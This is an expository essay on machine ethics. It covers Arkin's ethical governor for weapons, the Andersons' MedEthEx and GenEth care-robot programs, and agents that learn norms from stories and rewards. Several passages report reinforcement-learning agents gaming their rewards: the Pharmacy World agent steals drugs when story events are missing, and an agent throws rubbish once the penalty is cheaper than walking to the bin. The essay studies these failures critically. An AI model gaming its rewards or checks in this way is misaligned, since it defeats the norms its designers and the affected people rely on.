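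The closest Arkin comes to a reply is accountability after the event. According to Hyman, a message would go to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hopes would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. This record would make an override harder to hide, but the lawyers would work for the same military as the commander, and their review would come too late to save the people in the taxi.

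That is close to what Matthias calls a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants its speed kept within limits, so Watt's governor serves the owner's interests. An army wants to win, and Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that an impartial moral program would sometimes favour the enemy, which no army would accept. He proposes that independent designers write the program and make its code open to everyone, including the enemy. He also finds it unsurprising that a researcher with army funding reports success. Such funding is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong, and Arkin described them modestly in his own report.

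Matthias's deepest objection concerns dissent. He grants that soldiers sometimes behave badly, but compares replacing them with robots to sending machines to do everyone's shopping because some people shoplift. The comparison is weak, since a massacre justifies drastic measures far better than shoplifting does. He is more persuasive about soldiers who refuse immoral orders, as some did under the Third Reich and during the Arab Spring. Arkin's governor can also refuse, and might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript if the order is to bomb a hospital. But it can refuse only on grounds that someone stored beforehand, and a regime planning an atrocity would control what was stored.

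### From weapons to care, and to measurement

Nothing suggests that the US military adopted the governor. When Hyman asked whether the Defense Department meant to use it, Arkin answered, "You have to ask them," and added that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

In an interview for the website Robohub, Weng asked Arkin whether the same framework could regulate personal care robots. Arkin thought so, and said his group was already using what it called an "intervening" ethical governor for health care. Adapting the original design to care would take more than a new list of rules, because its default is to do nothing. That is usually safe for a missile but may not be for a care robot, as the first version of ALMI's fall rule showed.

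The US military's research agency has since turned from building such controls to measuring how well machines perform. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme. The contractors develop simulated environments that generate many versions of a military scenario, so that testers can measure how ethically difficult each version is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. They do not build weapons or the algorithms that run them.

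The programme takes its name from Isaac Asimov but doesn't implement his laws. A weapon that obeyed the First Law could not fire at anyone. DARPA's standard is "military operational values", meaning the principles and qualities that guide military personnel during operations, and adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of it. On Matthias's view, such a standard would have to leave room for a justified refusal. DARPA does plan to release the tools for anyone to use, which partly answers his complaint about secrecy. (The ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) is a separate project.)

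The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admits that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One difficulty is how to represent doubt, which Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the contractor RTX, described to The New Republic as "really more like probability". A probability can express doubt about whether a figure in a doorway is a combatant, and Arkin's certainty threshold already uses one. It is much less clear how to put a probability on whether the order to shoot was right.

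*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) returns to the trade-off that Arkin handled with a table. It describes a weapon that scores its options for force protection (keeping its own side safe) and for proportionality. The weapon would derive the weights for the two scores itself by running many simulated scenarios, and then decide whether to fire. This removes the arbitrary numbers in Arkin's table. But a commander who sets a necessity level can at least explain it to a court, whereas nobody would have chosen the weapon's weights. The proposal also assumes that the weapon's sensors supply reliable scores.

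Language models have also revived something like the governor. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests them on military doctrine with multiple-choice questions. It suggests that developers could use the data to train small models to flag violations in the output of larger planning systems, under human supervision. In Matthias's terms, these small models would be advisers from the start. *ARMOR 2025* warns that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use, because the questions leave out deception, uncertain sensors and most of the complexity of command.

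### Human judgement in the rules of 2026

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and it doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Arkin's robot might well meet the requirement. In a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Arkin adopts a definition of lethal autonomy in which no human initiates or confirms the attack on a target, but he says a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" because somebody has to give the robot its mission.

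Matthias calls the human in the loop a diversion. He describes a robot that detects a muzzle flash and has to shoot back within a tenth of a second, too soon for anyone to approve the shot. People can exercise judgement over such a weapon only in advance, when they choose its rules, thresholds and mission.

A supplier can also set its own limits. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and on February 27, 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch treats the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The organisation published this during a week of UN talks in Geneva and urged governments to strengthen protections for civilians. Matthias had argued in 2012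 for an international ban on building or using such robots, modelled on the agreements against landmines.

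## A care robot that learned a principle from ethicists' cases

Arkin could take his governor's rules from treaties and military orders. In hospitals and homes, people often agree about what to do in a particular case before anyone can state the rule behind their answer. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wrote programs that infer the rule from the answers. One of them, MedEthEx, covers cases in which patients refuse treatment, much as the fallen user refuses an ambulance.

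### Duties that other duties can outweigh

The Andersons and Chris Armen started with a program called Jeremy, which followed Jeremy Bentham's rule of maximizing pleasure. A user estimated how pleasant an action would be for each person affected, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. The arithmetic was easy, but *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) points out that most ethicists reject Bentham's theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

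Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty outweighs it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is binding unless a stranger collapses on the way there and needs help. Ross listed seven duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, but gave no method for deciding which is stronger in a given case. He told people to use their intuition, but Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing.

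MedEthEx was an attempt to supply the missing method for one medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but can't force the treatment on her. Three duties from a standard list in medical ethics matter here: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands her situation, is under no outside pressure, and isn't deciding because of pain, medication or an irrational fear.

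### Four cases turned into numbers

MedEthEx scores each action on each duty from −2 to 2. An action scores 2 for avoiding harm if it will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. MedEthEx scores actions for doing good in the same way. Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't.

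The program learned from four cases. The correct answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's ethicist, Susan Anderson. The numbers in brackets are the scores for harm, good and autonomy, in that order.

| The patient refuses | Accept | Try again | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of a long-held religious belief | (−2, −2, 2) | (2, 2, −1) | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
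| medicine that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, because he is depressed | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

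The last column holds the better action's scores minus the other action's scores. Reversing its signs produces four negative examples. The one for the antibiotic case is (4, 4, −3), which represents the mistaken view that the doctor should keep trying.

### How the program finds a rule

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. MedEthEx's rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences. One action counts as better than another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

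Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the search step by step for a later program. Applied to the medical cases, the search starts with a clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest possible difference. This clause accepts everything, including the negative examples, so the program raises the minimums until no negative example passes. If that also excludes some positive examples, the program adds another clause for them.

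For the antibiotic case, raising the minimum for autonomy to 3 is enough, because no negative example scores above 2. The rumour case needs three minimums:

- A minimum of −1 for harm shuts out (−2, −2, 2), the negative of the chemotherapy case.
- A minimum of −3 for doing good shuts out (0, −4, 2), the negative of the surgery case.
- A minimum of −1 for autonomy shuts out the other two, (0, 2, −2) and (4, 4, −3).

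With $h$, $b$ and $a$ for the differences in harm, good and autonomy, the full rule is

$$(a \ge 3) \vee (h \ge -1 \wedge b \ge -3 \wedge a \ge -1) \vee (h \ge 1 \wedge a \ge -2) \vee (b \ge 3 \wedge a \ge -2)$$

Anderson and colleagues translate this into the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good.

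The dilemma has only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of good and two of autonomy), so anyone can check the rule by hand. The rule was learned from answers to four of these cases and also decides the other fourteen. Under it, the worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals, and two others where no harm threatens and the treatment would do little or no good. In the remaining seven cases, the worker should try again.

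A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. The Andersons proved that such a program can't reproduce the ethicists' answers, and two of the four cases are enough to show why. If the weights are positive, the antibiotic case requires $3w_a > 4(w_h + w_b)$, while the chemotherapy case requires $w_h + w_b > w_a$. Together they imply $3w_a > 4w_a$, which is impossible. But this result depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for good and 1 for autonomy would match the learned rule in all 18 cases.

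### The fallen user as a new case

Suppose the user who fell may have broken her hip and refuses an ambulance because hospitals frighten her. Treatment would prevent severe harm and greatly improve her life, and her irrational fear makes her refusal less than fully autonomous. Trying again to persuade her scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting her refusal scores (−2, −2, 1), so the difference in favour of trying again is (4, 4, −2), which satisfies the third clause. The reverse difference, (−4, −4, 2), satisfies no clause, so under the rule the robot should keep trying.

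If she refuses out of settled conviction instead, accepting her refusal scores 2 for autonomy. The difference in favour of accepting is then (−4, −4, 3), as in the antibiotic case, so under the rule the robot should leave her alone. Changing one score by a single point reverses the decision. MedEthEx relies on a health worker for the information behind that score, but a care robot would have to work out for itself whether her fear is irrational. The rule also covers only persuasion, so it doesn't settle whether to call an ambulance if she keeps saying no.

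The dilemma also assumes a competent patient, but the competence of a patient with mild cognitive impairment may be in doubt. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have this condition, and ALMI's designers built their robot for somebody who has it.

MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later program that advises on a wider range of medical dilemmas. Its developers trained it on clinical cases and used fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of concepts whose links have different strengths.

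### When the Nao reminds and when it reports

The Andersons' next program, EthEl, ran on a Nao, the small humanoid that Bremner and colleagues also used. According to Sharkey, the robot decides whether to remind a patient to take her medicine and whether to report her to an overseer if she doesn't. GlobalSpec, an engineering website, lists three factors in these decisions: the good the medicine would do, the harm of going without it, and respect for the patient's autonomy. The robot should back off if the patient refuses a painkiller, but it may insist or report her if going without the medicine would put her at serious risk.

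The timing depends on what a doctor enters: when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much benefit the patient would lose and how soon. The scores for reminding rise as the hours pass, and the robot speaks once its principle ranks reminding above staying silent. If she still refuses, it notifies the overseer once the principle ranks notifying above leaving her alone. The doctor's figures therefore determine how long the robot respects a refusal. They don't include her reasons for refusing, although a patient's reason decided the antibiotic case.

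In later work, the Andersons and Vincent Berenz applied a principle to everything the robot does. Their 2017 paper, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describes a robot that turns its perceptions into a table scoring six actions on seven duties, then takes the action its principle ranks highest. The actions include charging its battery as well as reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. Their 2018 paper, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, reports versions for a simulated robot and a real one.

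Unlike the verified aircraft, this robot considers ethics even when its ordinary plans haven't failed. But it would help a choking user only if its software could detect choking and its table of actions included a suitable one.

### A program that asks for missing duties

MedEthEx took its duties from a textbook. Michael Anderson told Franz Inc., whose programming software the Andersons used, that the Nao work was preliminary to GenEth. This program starts without any duties. An ethicist enters a case, says which action is better, and names the relevant features and how strongly each is present. GenEth infers a duty to maximize a feature if the better action has more of it, and to minimize the feature if the better action has less.

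GenEth also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist has given opposite answers, either an answer is wrong or the description is missing something. The ethicist then has to add a feature or use a finer scale. This check is useful because people in ordinary discussion can contradict themselves for years without noticing.

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate GenEth with a car that can take over from its human driver. An ethicist judged six cases, deciding, for instance, that the car should take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of his lane but not from one who is speeding to hospital with a passenger. GenEth produced a rule with five clauses from these six answers. One clause favours the action that keeps the car closer to the speed limit, as long as that action isn't clearly worse at preventing imminent harm.

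If driving slightly over the limit on an empty road gets the same speed score as the hospital trip (1 for taking over, −1 for leaving the driver in control), that clause requires the car to take over. Many drivers would find this outrageous. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything such a car would face, and they expect further cases to refine the rule.

### Learned values in a readable rule

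In a 2008 reply to Wallach and Allen on the blog Moral Machines, the Andersons called their newer approach "far from" top-down because it assumes no particular duties. GenEth is still a hybrid, because it learns the duties and how to balance them but produces a rule that people can read. An agent that learns from rewards usually doesn't produce such a rule.

A readable rule also lets people trace a decision to its source. If a robot keeps urging a patient to have chemotherapy, her family can find the clause responsible and the case that produced it, and dispute either one. Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason and partly because it works with very few examples. Statistical methods usually need many more, and cases on which ethicists agree are scarce.

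The method still leaves people a good deal to decide in advance. Somebody has to describe a frightened patient's situation in a row of whole numbers, and two people could easily disagree about the numbers while agreeing about what to do. The Andersons leave time and probability to the parts of the system that supply the scores, so those parts have to put a small chance of death and the certainty of a bruise on the same scale before the principle is applied.

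### Did the ethicists agree?

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers with those of ethicists. It had 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched the program's.

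That figure overstates the program's agreement with other ethicists, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without her answers, the program matched 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, for which GenEth is bound to give the answer it was taught. Agreement on those questions is evidence that other ethicists share the project ethicist's views. Only the remaining questions test whether the principle extends to new cases.

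A majority of the five agreed with the program on every question, and all five did on 17 of the 28. One question involved a driver mildly over the speed limit, so most of them apparently accepted the program's answer there too. The Andersons suspect that clearer wording would have increased agreement.

### Experts or everybody

Drivers and ethicists might well disagree about that car, which raises the question of whose judgement should train a robot. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* comes from a team that surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts on whether a robot may deceive people for their own benefit, for example while playing a board game with a child or teaching an older adult to sort pills.

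A weakness of popular morality is that what most people do, or even approve of, may be wrong. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* uses the example of speeding. Most drivers may exceed the limit, but that doesn't make it ethical. Popular morality is also hard to determine, since values may differ between groups and change over time.

The team counted as an expert any philosophy professor who teaches ethics. It admits that this test is imperfect, that these professors may know little about how people interact with robots, and that ethicists disagree profoundly. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues respond to the lack of an agreed theory by having a robot draw on cases from several theories.

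Potential users are another source of moral judgements. A Robohub article argues for asking them, on the grounds that robotic carers will succeed only if users accept them. Its example is Annie, a woman who refuses the medicine her care robot offers. Acceptance is a poor guide to what is right, because people may accept a robot that flatters them. But Annie has to live with the robot's reminders, and she may notice problems that a philosophy professor would miss. ALMI's designers had users and specialists write the rules together, which at least gave both groups a chance to object.

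*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* recommends looking for answers that the public and experts agree on, starting with narrow situations such as board games. Where people can't agree, it would let a robot do something that at least some people consider reasonable, preferably when little is at stake.

### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. They expect this to rule out few decisions, because they think people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. For example, most people would probably accept that a robot should mention a missed heart pill but shouldn't nag about a painkiller.

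The test results suggest that the restriction would exclude a lot. The most contested of the four areas was whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built to resolve. Anderson and Anderson now think machines are unlikely to work in this area because it is too ethically sensitive. A user who falls and refuses an ambulance raises much the same question, so on their view a robot shouldn't settle that either.

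Moral judgement matters most where no answer is plainly correct, so a rule of acting only on agreement excludes many of the situations that need it. But informed people can agree on some cases where several duties conflict. In one of the driving cases, a bale of hay lies ahead, another vehicle is close behind, and the driver has started to brake. A simple rule such as "always brake for obstacles" would cause a crash, yet informed people can agree on the answer. A robot that handled such conflicts well would be useful even if it never acted in disputed cases.

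The robot would still have to recognise disputed cases. GenEth's clauses return an answer for any set of scores, whether or not ethicists would agree with it. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a future version might attach a degree of certainty to each clause, based on how large a majority supported the cases behind it. That would help with situations resembling the training cases, but an unfamiliar situation could satisfy a clause with unanimous support and still divide the experts.

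A robot that recognised the dispute would still have to act. MedEthEx could leave the decision to the health worker using it, but a robot alone with a woman on the floor has no neutral option. Notifying an overseer would hand the decision to a person, but it would also reveal something she may have wanted to keep private.

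## Agents that learn norms from stories, people and rewards

The Andersons' programs needed an ethicist to judge and score every case. Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, chose stories as their source of norms because almost anyone could supply them. People who describe a trip to the shops usually have the shopper queue and pay, without being asked for a rule about queuing. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* argues that machines should learn values because programmers can't list them all.

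Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a simulated town on a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home. It can buy weak drugs with money, or strong drugs with money and a prescription. Stealing the money or the drugs takes fewer actions, so an agent rewarded only for bringing the strong drugs home will tend to steal them.

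### Turning stories into rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually finds the policy (a choice of action for every situation) that yields the highest total reward. Harrison and Riedl's system, Quixote, uses stories to set the rewards.

Quixote first groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "withdraw money". It then builds a plot graph that records which events must come before others (a shopper reaches the pharmacy before buying anything there) and which never occur in the same story. From the graph, it produces a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete story.

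The agent keeps track of its place in the tree and earns a reward only when an action moves it to the next event. Without this rule, an agent rewarded for entering the bank could collect points forever by walking in and out. In Pharmacy World, the reward is 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event. The agent loses one point for every other action.

A made-up set of four stories shows how this works:

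- The shopper gets a prescription, withdraws money, buys strong drugs and goes home.
- The shopper withdraws money, gets a prescription, buys strong drugs and goes home.
- The shopper withdraws money, buys weak drugs and goes home.
- The shopper fails to get a prescription, withdraws money, buys weak drugs and goes home.

Withdrawing money and going home occur in all four stories, so each earns 10 points. Getting a prescription and buying strong drugs each occur in two, so each earns 5. Suppose the honest trip in the first story takes 20 actions, four of which complete an event, while stealing the strong drugs and running home takes nine actions.

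| Trip | Actions | Points for story events | Points for other actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 5 + 10 + 5 + 10 = 30 | −16 | 14 |
| Theft | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

The thief earns nothing for going home, because no story goes straight from the start to going home. Stealing takes 11 fewer actions but earns 23 fewer points.

Harrison and Riedl's own plot graph was much larger, with 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes. They wrote it by hand instead of collecting stories from the public. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned to visit the clinic, the bank and the pharmacy and to pay for the strong drugs. Medical examinations in Pharmacy World fail a quarter of the time. If the one at the clinic failed, the agent went to the bank and then tried the doctor. If that examination failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

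### How one missing event brings back theft

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed 83 people replays of the Quixote agent next to replays of another agent and asked which seemed more humanlike. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for returning home with drugs, viewers chose Quixote 74 times and the other agent 20 times, and called the rest a tie. In 91 comparisons with an agent that copied human players, they chose the copying agent 42 times and Quixote 14 times. Viewers were judging how human the agents seemed, not how well they behaved. Their answers were also noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote and the copying agent behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 viewers picked one as more humanlike.

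Storytellers don't know which actions an agent can take, so Quixote has to match the events in their stories to actions and may fail to find a match. To test the effect of missing information, Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the tree. Most removals did no harm, but the agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

The four made-up stories show why. Without the buying events, the honest trip earns 25 points for the remaining events and loses 17 for other actions, for a total of 8. An agent that visits the clinic and the bank but then steals the drugs from the shelf, despite having the money to pay for them, scores 9 because it skips the step of asking the pharmacist.

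A wrong match can do the same damage. When Quixote compared phrases by the similarity of their words, it matched "buy strong drugs" both to purchasing the drugs and to picking them up. The agent then picked them up and left without buying them, unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

The method also gives the agent no reason to help with anything the stories omit. If another customer collapsed in the queue, the agent would lose a point for every action it took to help her. Reinforcement learning lets the agent depart from the stories, but only where that increases its reward.

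### Stories about a robbery

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) later used 60 stories written by crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers described how they thought a bank robbery would go, with a robber called John and a teller called Sally. Quixote learned to act out a robbery from these stories.

Without the stories, an agent rewarded when John left with the money had him open the till, take the cash and walk out without dealing with anybody. An agent that learned from the stories also had him interact with people, including showing Sally his gun. When events were matched to actions most loosely, showing the gun earned the reward for many different events. Harrison and Riedl count even this behaviour as consistent with the stories, but admit that most viewers would find it unnatural.

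The experiment was about believable characters for video games, so nothing went wrong by its own standards. But Quixote is clearly weak as a method of teaching norms, because the stories show how people expect a bank robbery to go and nothing in the system marks the robbery itself as wrong. Georgia Tech said in its announcement of Quixote that the system earns rewards for acting like the protagonist instead of the antagonist, which works as long as the protagonist is a decent person.

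Riedl acknowledged that somebody has to choose who tells the stories. When the interviewer in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) suggested that he was putting his own values into the robot, Riedl answered that they would be the values of "whomever we choose to tell the stories".

One remedy is to use stories that show bad behaviour as bad. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) uses data from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well in the same situation. A learner can use the contrast to identify which conduct to avoid, but only in situations that a children's magazine would cover.

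*Story Shaping* (2023) needs only one story. The program turns it into a graph of facts, builds a second graph of the world around the agent, and rewards actions that make the two more alike. One test is a text game in which the player wakes up and has to go to work. This removes the need to collect hundreds of stories, but it gives a single storyteller a lot of influence.

Stories also leave out details that people take for granted. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) doubts that stories could describe something as intricate as driving a car. A story about a good carer might say that she "helped the old man up" without mentioning that she first checked his neck.

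### Teaching norms as people teach children

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz start from how people acquire norms. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five components:

- a system of norms
- a moral vocabulary
- moral cognition and affect, meaning the ability to judge conduct and respond to it emotionally
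- moral decision making and action
- moral communication, such as explaining or apologising for what one did

The Pharmacy World agent has part of the first component and part of the fourth. It queues and pays, but it couldn't explain to an impatient owner why it hadn't just taken the drugs. Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent, with obligations and some rights, if they think it has norms, a vocabulary and at least one of the other three components. Since this depends on what people perceive, they might also treat a robot with fluent apologies but poor norms as a moral agent.

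Norms are hard to program because they depend heavily on context. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle observes that punching somebody is acceptable only in certain roles or situations, and that speaking up is fine in some conversations but not others. People can tell from a room, an object or a person's role which norms apply, and they know when one norm overrides another. Malle speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language.

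Malle describes two ways children learn norms, and thinks a robot could use both. First, children notice regularities in how people behave and watch what happens when somebody breaks the pattern. A severe response suggests a strict rule, while a mild one suggests a habit. Second, they learn from people who show or tell them what to do, or order them to do it. This teaching matters for norms against things people rarely do, and for places the child has never been.

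A robot can detect regularities fairly easily, but assessing how strongly people react to a violation is harder. Because a robot doesn't have years of family life to learn from, Malle suggests that it could watch film and television while people help it label what it sees. These may be a poor sample of ordinary conduct, since films rarely dwell on routine behaviour such as waiting one's turn. Direct teaching avoids this problem, but the robot must store each rule together with its context. For example, a resident who says "don't talk to me now" during a phone call means only until the call ends.

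Malle argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. He adds that robots will have limited roles, so a robot in a senior home needn't know how to behave in a kindergarten. The second point is sound, but the first is too simple. In many care homes, the residents, their families and the night staff would disagree about when to override a resident's refusal. And if the staff habitually discussed confused residents in front of them and nobody objected, a robot that learned from what people usually do and how others react would learn to treat this as acceptable.

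The psychology behind the proposal was also unfinished. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that there was not yet a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the values behind observed behaviour by looking for a reward that the behaviour would maximize. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that maximizes it. A robot could watch an experienced carer, infer what she is trying to achieve, and pursue the same goals in situations where it has never seen her.

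The difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any conduct at all, because no action is then better than another. Even among sensible rewards, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a robot assumes that a carer values a call for help after a fall at

$$w_h \times \text{harm} - w_a$$

where $w_h$ is the weight she gives to each unit of harm that the call prevents, and $w_a$ is the cost of overriding a refusal. She calls if the total is positive. The robot has watched her deal with two people who refused help. She called for one who was bleeding heavily (harm 4) and didn't call for one who had a bruise (harm 1). These choices imply that

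$$4w_h > w_a > w_h$$

so overriding a refusal costs her somewhere between one and four times as much as a unit of harm. Now a user who may have broken her hip (harm 3) refuses an ambulance. If the ratio is 2, the carer would call, and if it is 3.5, she wouldn't. Both numbers fit everything the robot has observed. She may also have left the bruised man alone because the phone was downstairs, in which case his refusal had nothing to do with it.

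More observations would narrow the range of possible rewards. Bayesian versions of the method assign probabilities to these rewards instead of picking one, so a robot could detect when plausible rewards favour different actions and ask somebody. But the robot learns from the carer's actions, which are only as good as her judgement. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, recommend that expert demonstrators know about competing ethical views, so that the machine doesn't simply copy one person's morality. They also observe that some of this work looks more like learning preferences than learning ethics, as with a robot chef that learns which meals its owner will like.

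Norms about an agent's past actions cause another problem. An agent that paid for its medicine and one that stole it can end up in the same state, outside the pharmacy with the drugs and an empty wallet. According to *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning can't infer such norms by itself unless each state includes enough of the agent's history. Quixote's trajectory tree provides this history, because the agent's place in the tree shows which events it has completed.

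*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) proposes a method, written in formal logic, for a machine to choose whom to learn from. The machine admires an action if it believes the action has positive total value and no bad consequences. A person whose actions it admires often enough becomes an exemplar, and the machine generalises from what that person habitually does. For example, if the exemplar is honest with Jack and with Jill, the machine learns to be honest with everyone.

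The definition of admiration requires the machine to already have a measure of good and bad consequences. It also excludes many of the choices a care robot most needs to learn from. Calling an ambulance for a woman who refuses one has at least one bad consequence, so the machine could not admire anyone for doing it, even if the decision was wise.

### What a penalty buys

Most researchers write the ethics into the reward function themselves. Vishwanath and colleagues searched for papers published before January 2024 that combined reinforcement learning with machine ethics. They found 605 candidates and kept 62 according to their introduction, or 48 according to their description of the selection process. Their tables list 22 papers that changed the reward function and eight that changed the policy directly. The number of publications rose steadily after 2020 and peaked in 2023.

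A common design gives the agent one reward for its task and another for behaving ethically. In the "public civility game", rubbish blocks an agent's way, and the agent has to learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step and the trip to the bin takes six extra steps. A penalty of seven points for throwing rubbish is then enough to make the agent use the bin. But the agent weighs the penalty against the extra steps instead of following the norm the designer intended. If somebody moves the bin so that the trip takes ten extra steps, the agent will go back to throwing rubbish, because it loses fewer points that way.

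The review also shows that these papers provide little evidence about which method is best. Few research teams used the same test, except for a family of problems about sharing resources fairly. They generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, and an agent with a penalty for bad conduct should win that comparison easily. Many tests used grid worlds with forbidden squares, where it is hard to see anything specifically moral.

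Most of the papers also don't specify who decided what counts as ethical. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics" and want closer links with moral philosophy and psychology. They think researchers should accept that combining constraints with multi-objective rewards can produce a good deal of ethical behaviour, and should now study how to represent ethics in those terms. That seems the right priority. The learning algorithm in the bin example is good enough, but somebody still has to decide whether any walk is long enough to excuse throwing rubbish at people.

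### A norm checker over a learned policy

A designer who doesn't want to assign a numerical value to a norm can write it in logic and forbid the agent to break it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed such a hybrid, in which the agent learns from rewards but gives priority to obeying explicit norms. Others have tried the combination on a "vegan" version of the video game *Pac-Man*, in which it is wrong to eat the ghosts. Obeying this norm means giving up points, since eating ghosts earns them in the ordinary game. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed two papers on this game. In one of them, Neufeld and others set out to enforce ethical goals over policies that an agent has already learned.

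Pharmacy World is a convenient place to see how such a checker would work. Q-learning, the method that Harrison and Riedl used, estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A norm checker removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the best of the rest:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \text{permitted}(s)} Q(s, a)$$

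Suppose the agent has learned only to bring the strong drugs home quickly, and the checker's one norm is that the agent must not take drugs without paying. As long as the checker has correct information about what the agent has paid for, it guarantees that the agent never breaks this norm, whatever values the agent has learned. Unlike the penalty for throwing rubbish, this guarantee holds however long the honest route becomes.

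With the figures used earlier, obeying the norm would lengthen the trip from nine actions to as many as 20. The result is worse if designers add the checker after training. The agent then still relies on values it learned when it could steal, so it walks straight to the shelf. The checker blocks the theft, and the best remaining action according to those values is to stay close to the drugs, so the agent could wait there forever. To avoid this, designers can train the agent with the checker in place, so that it learns the value of going to the bank.

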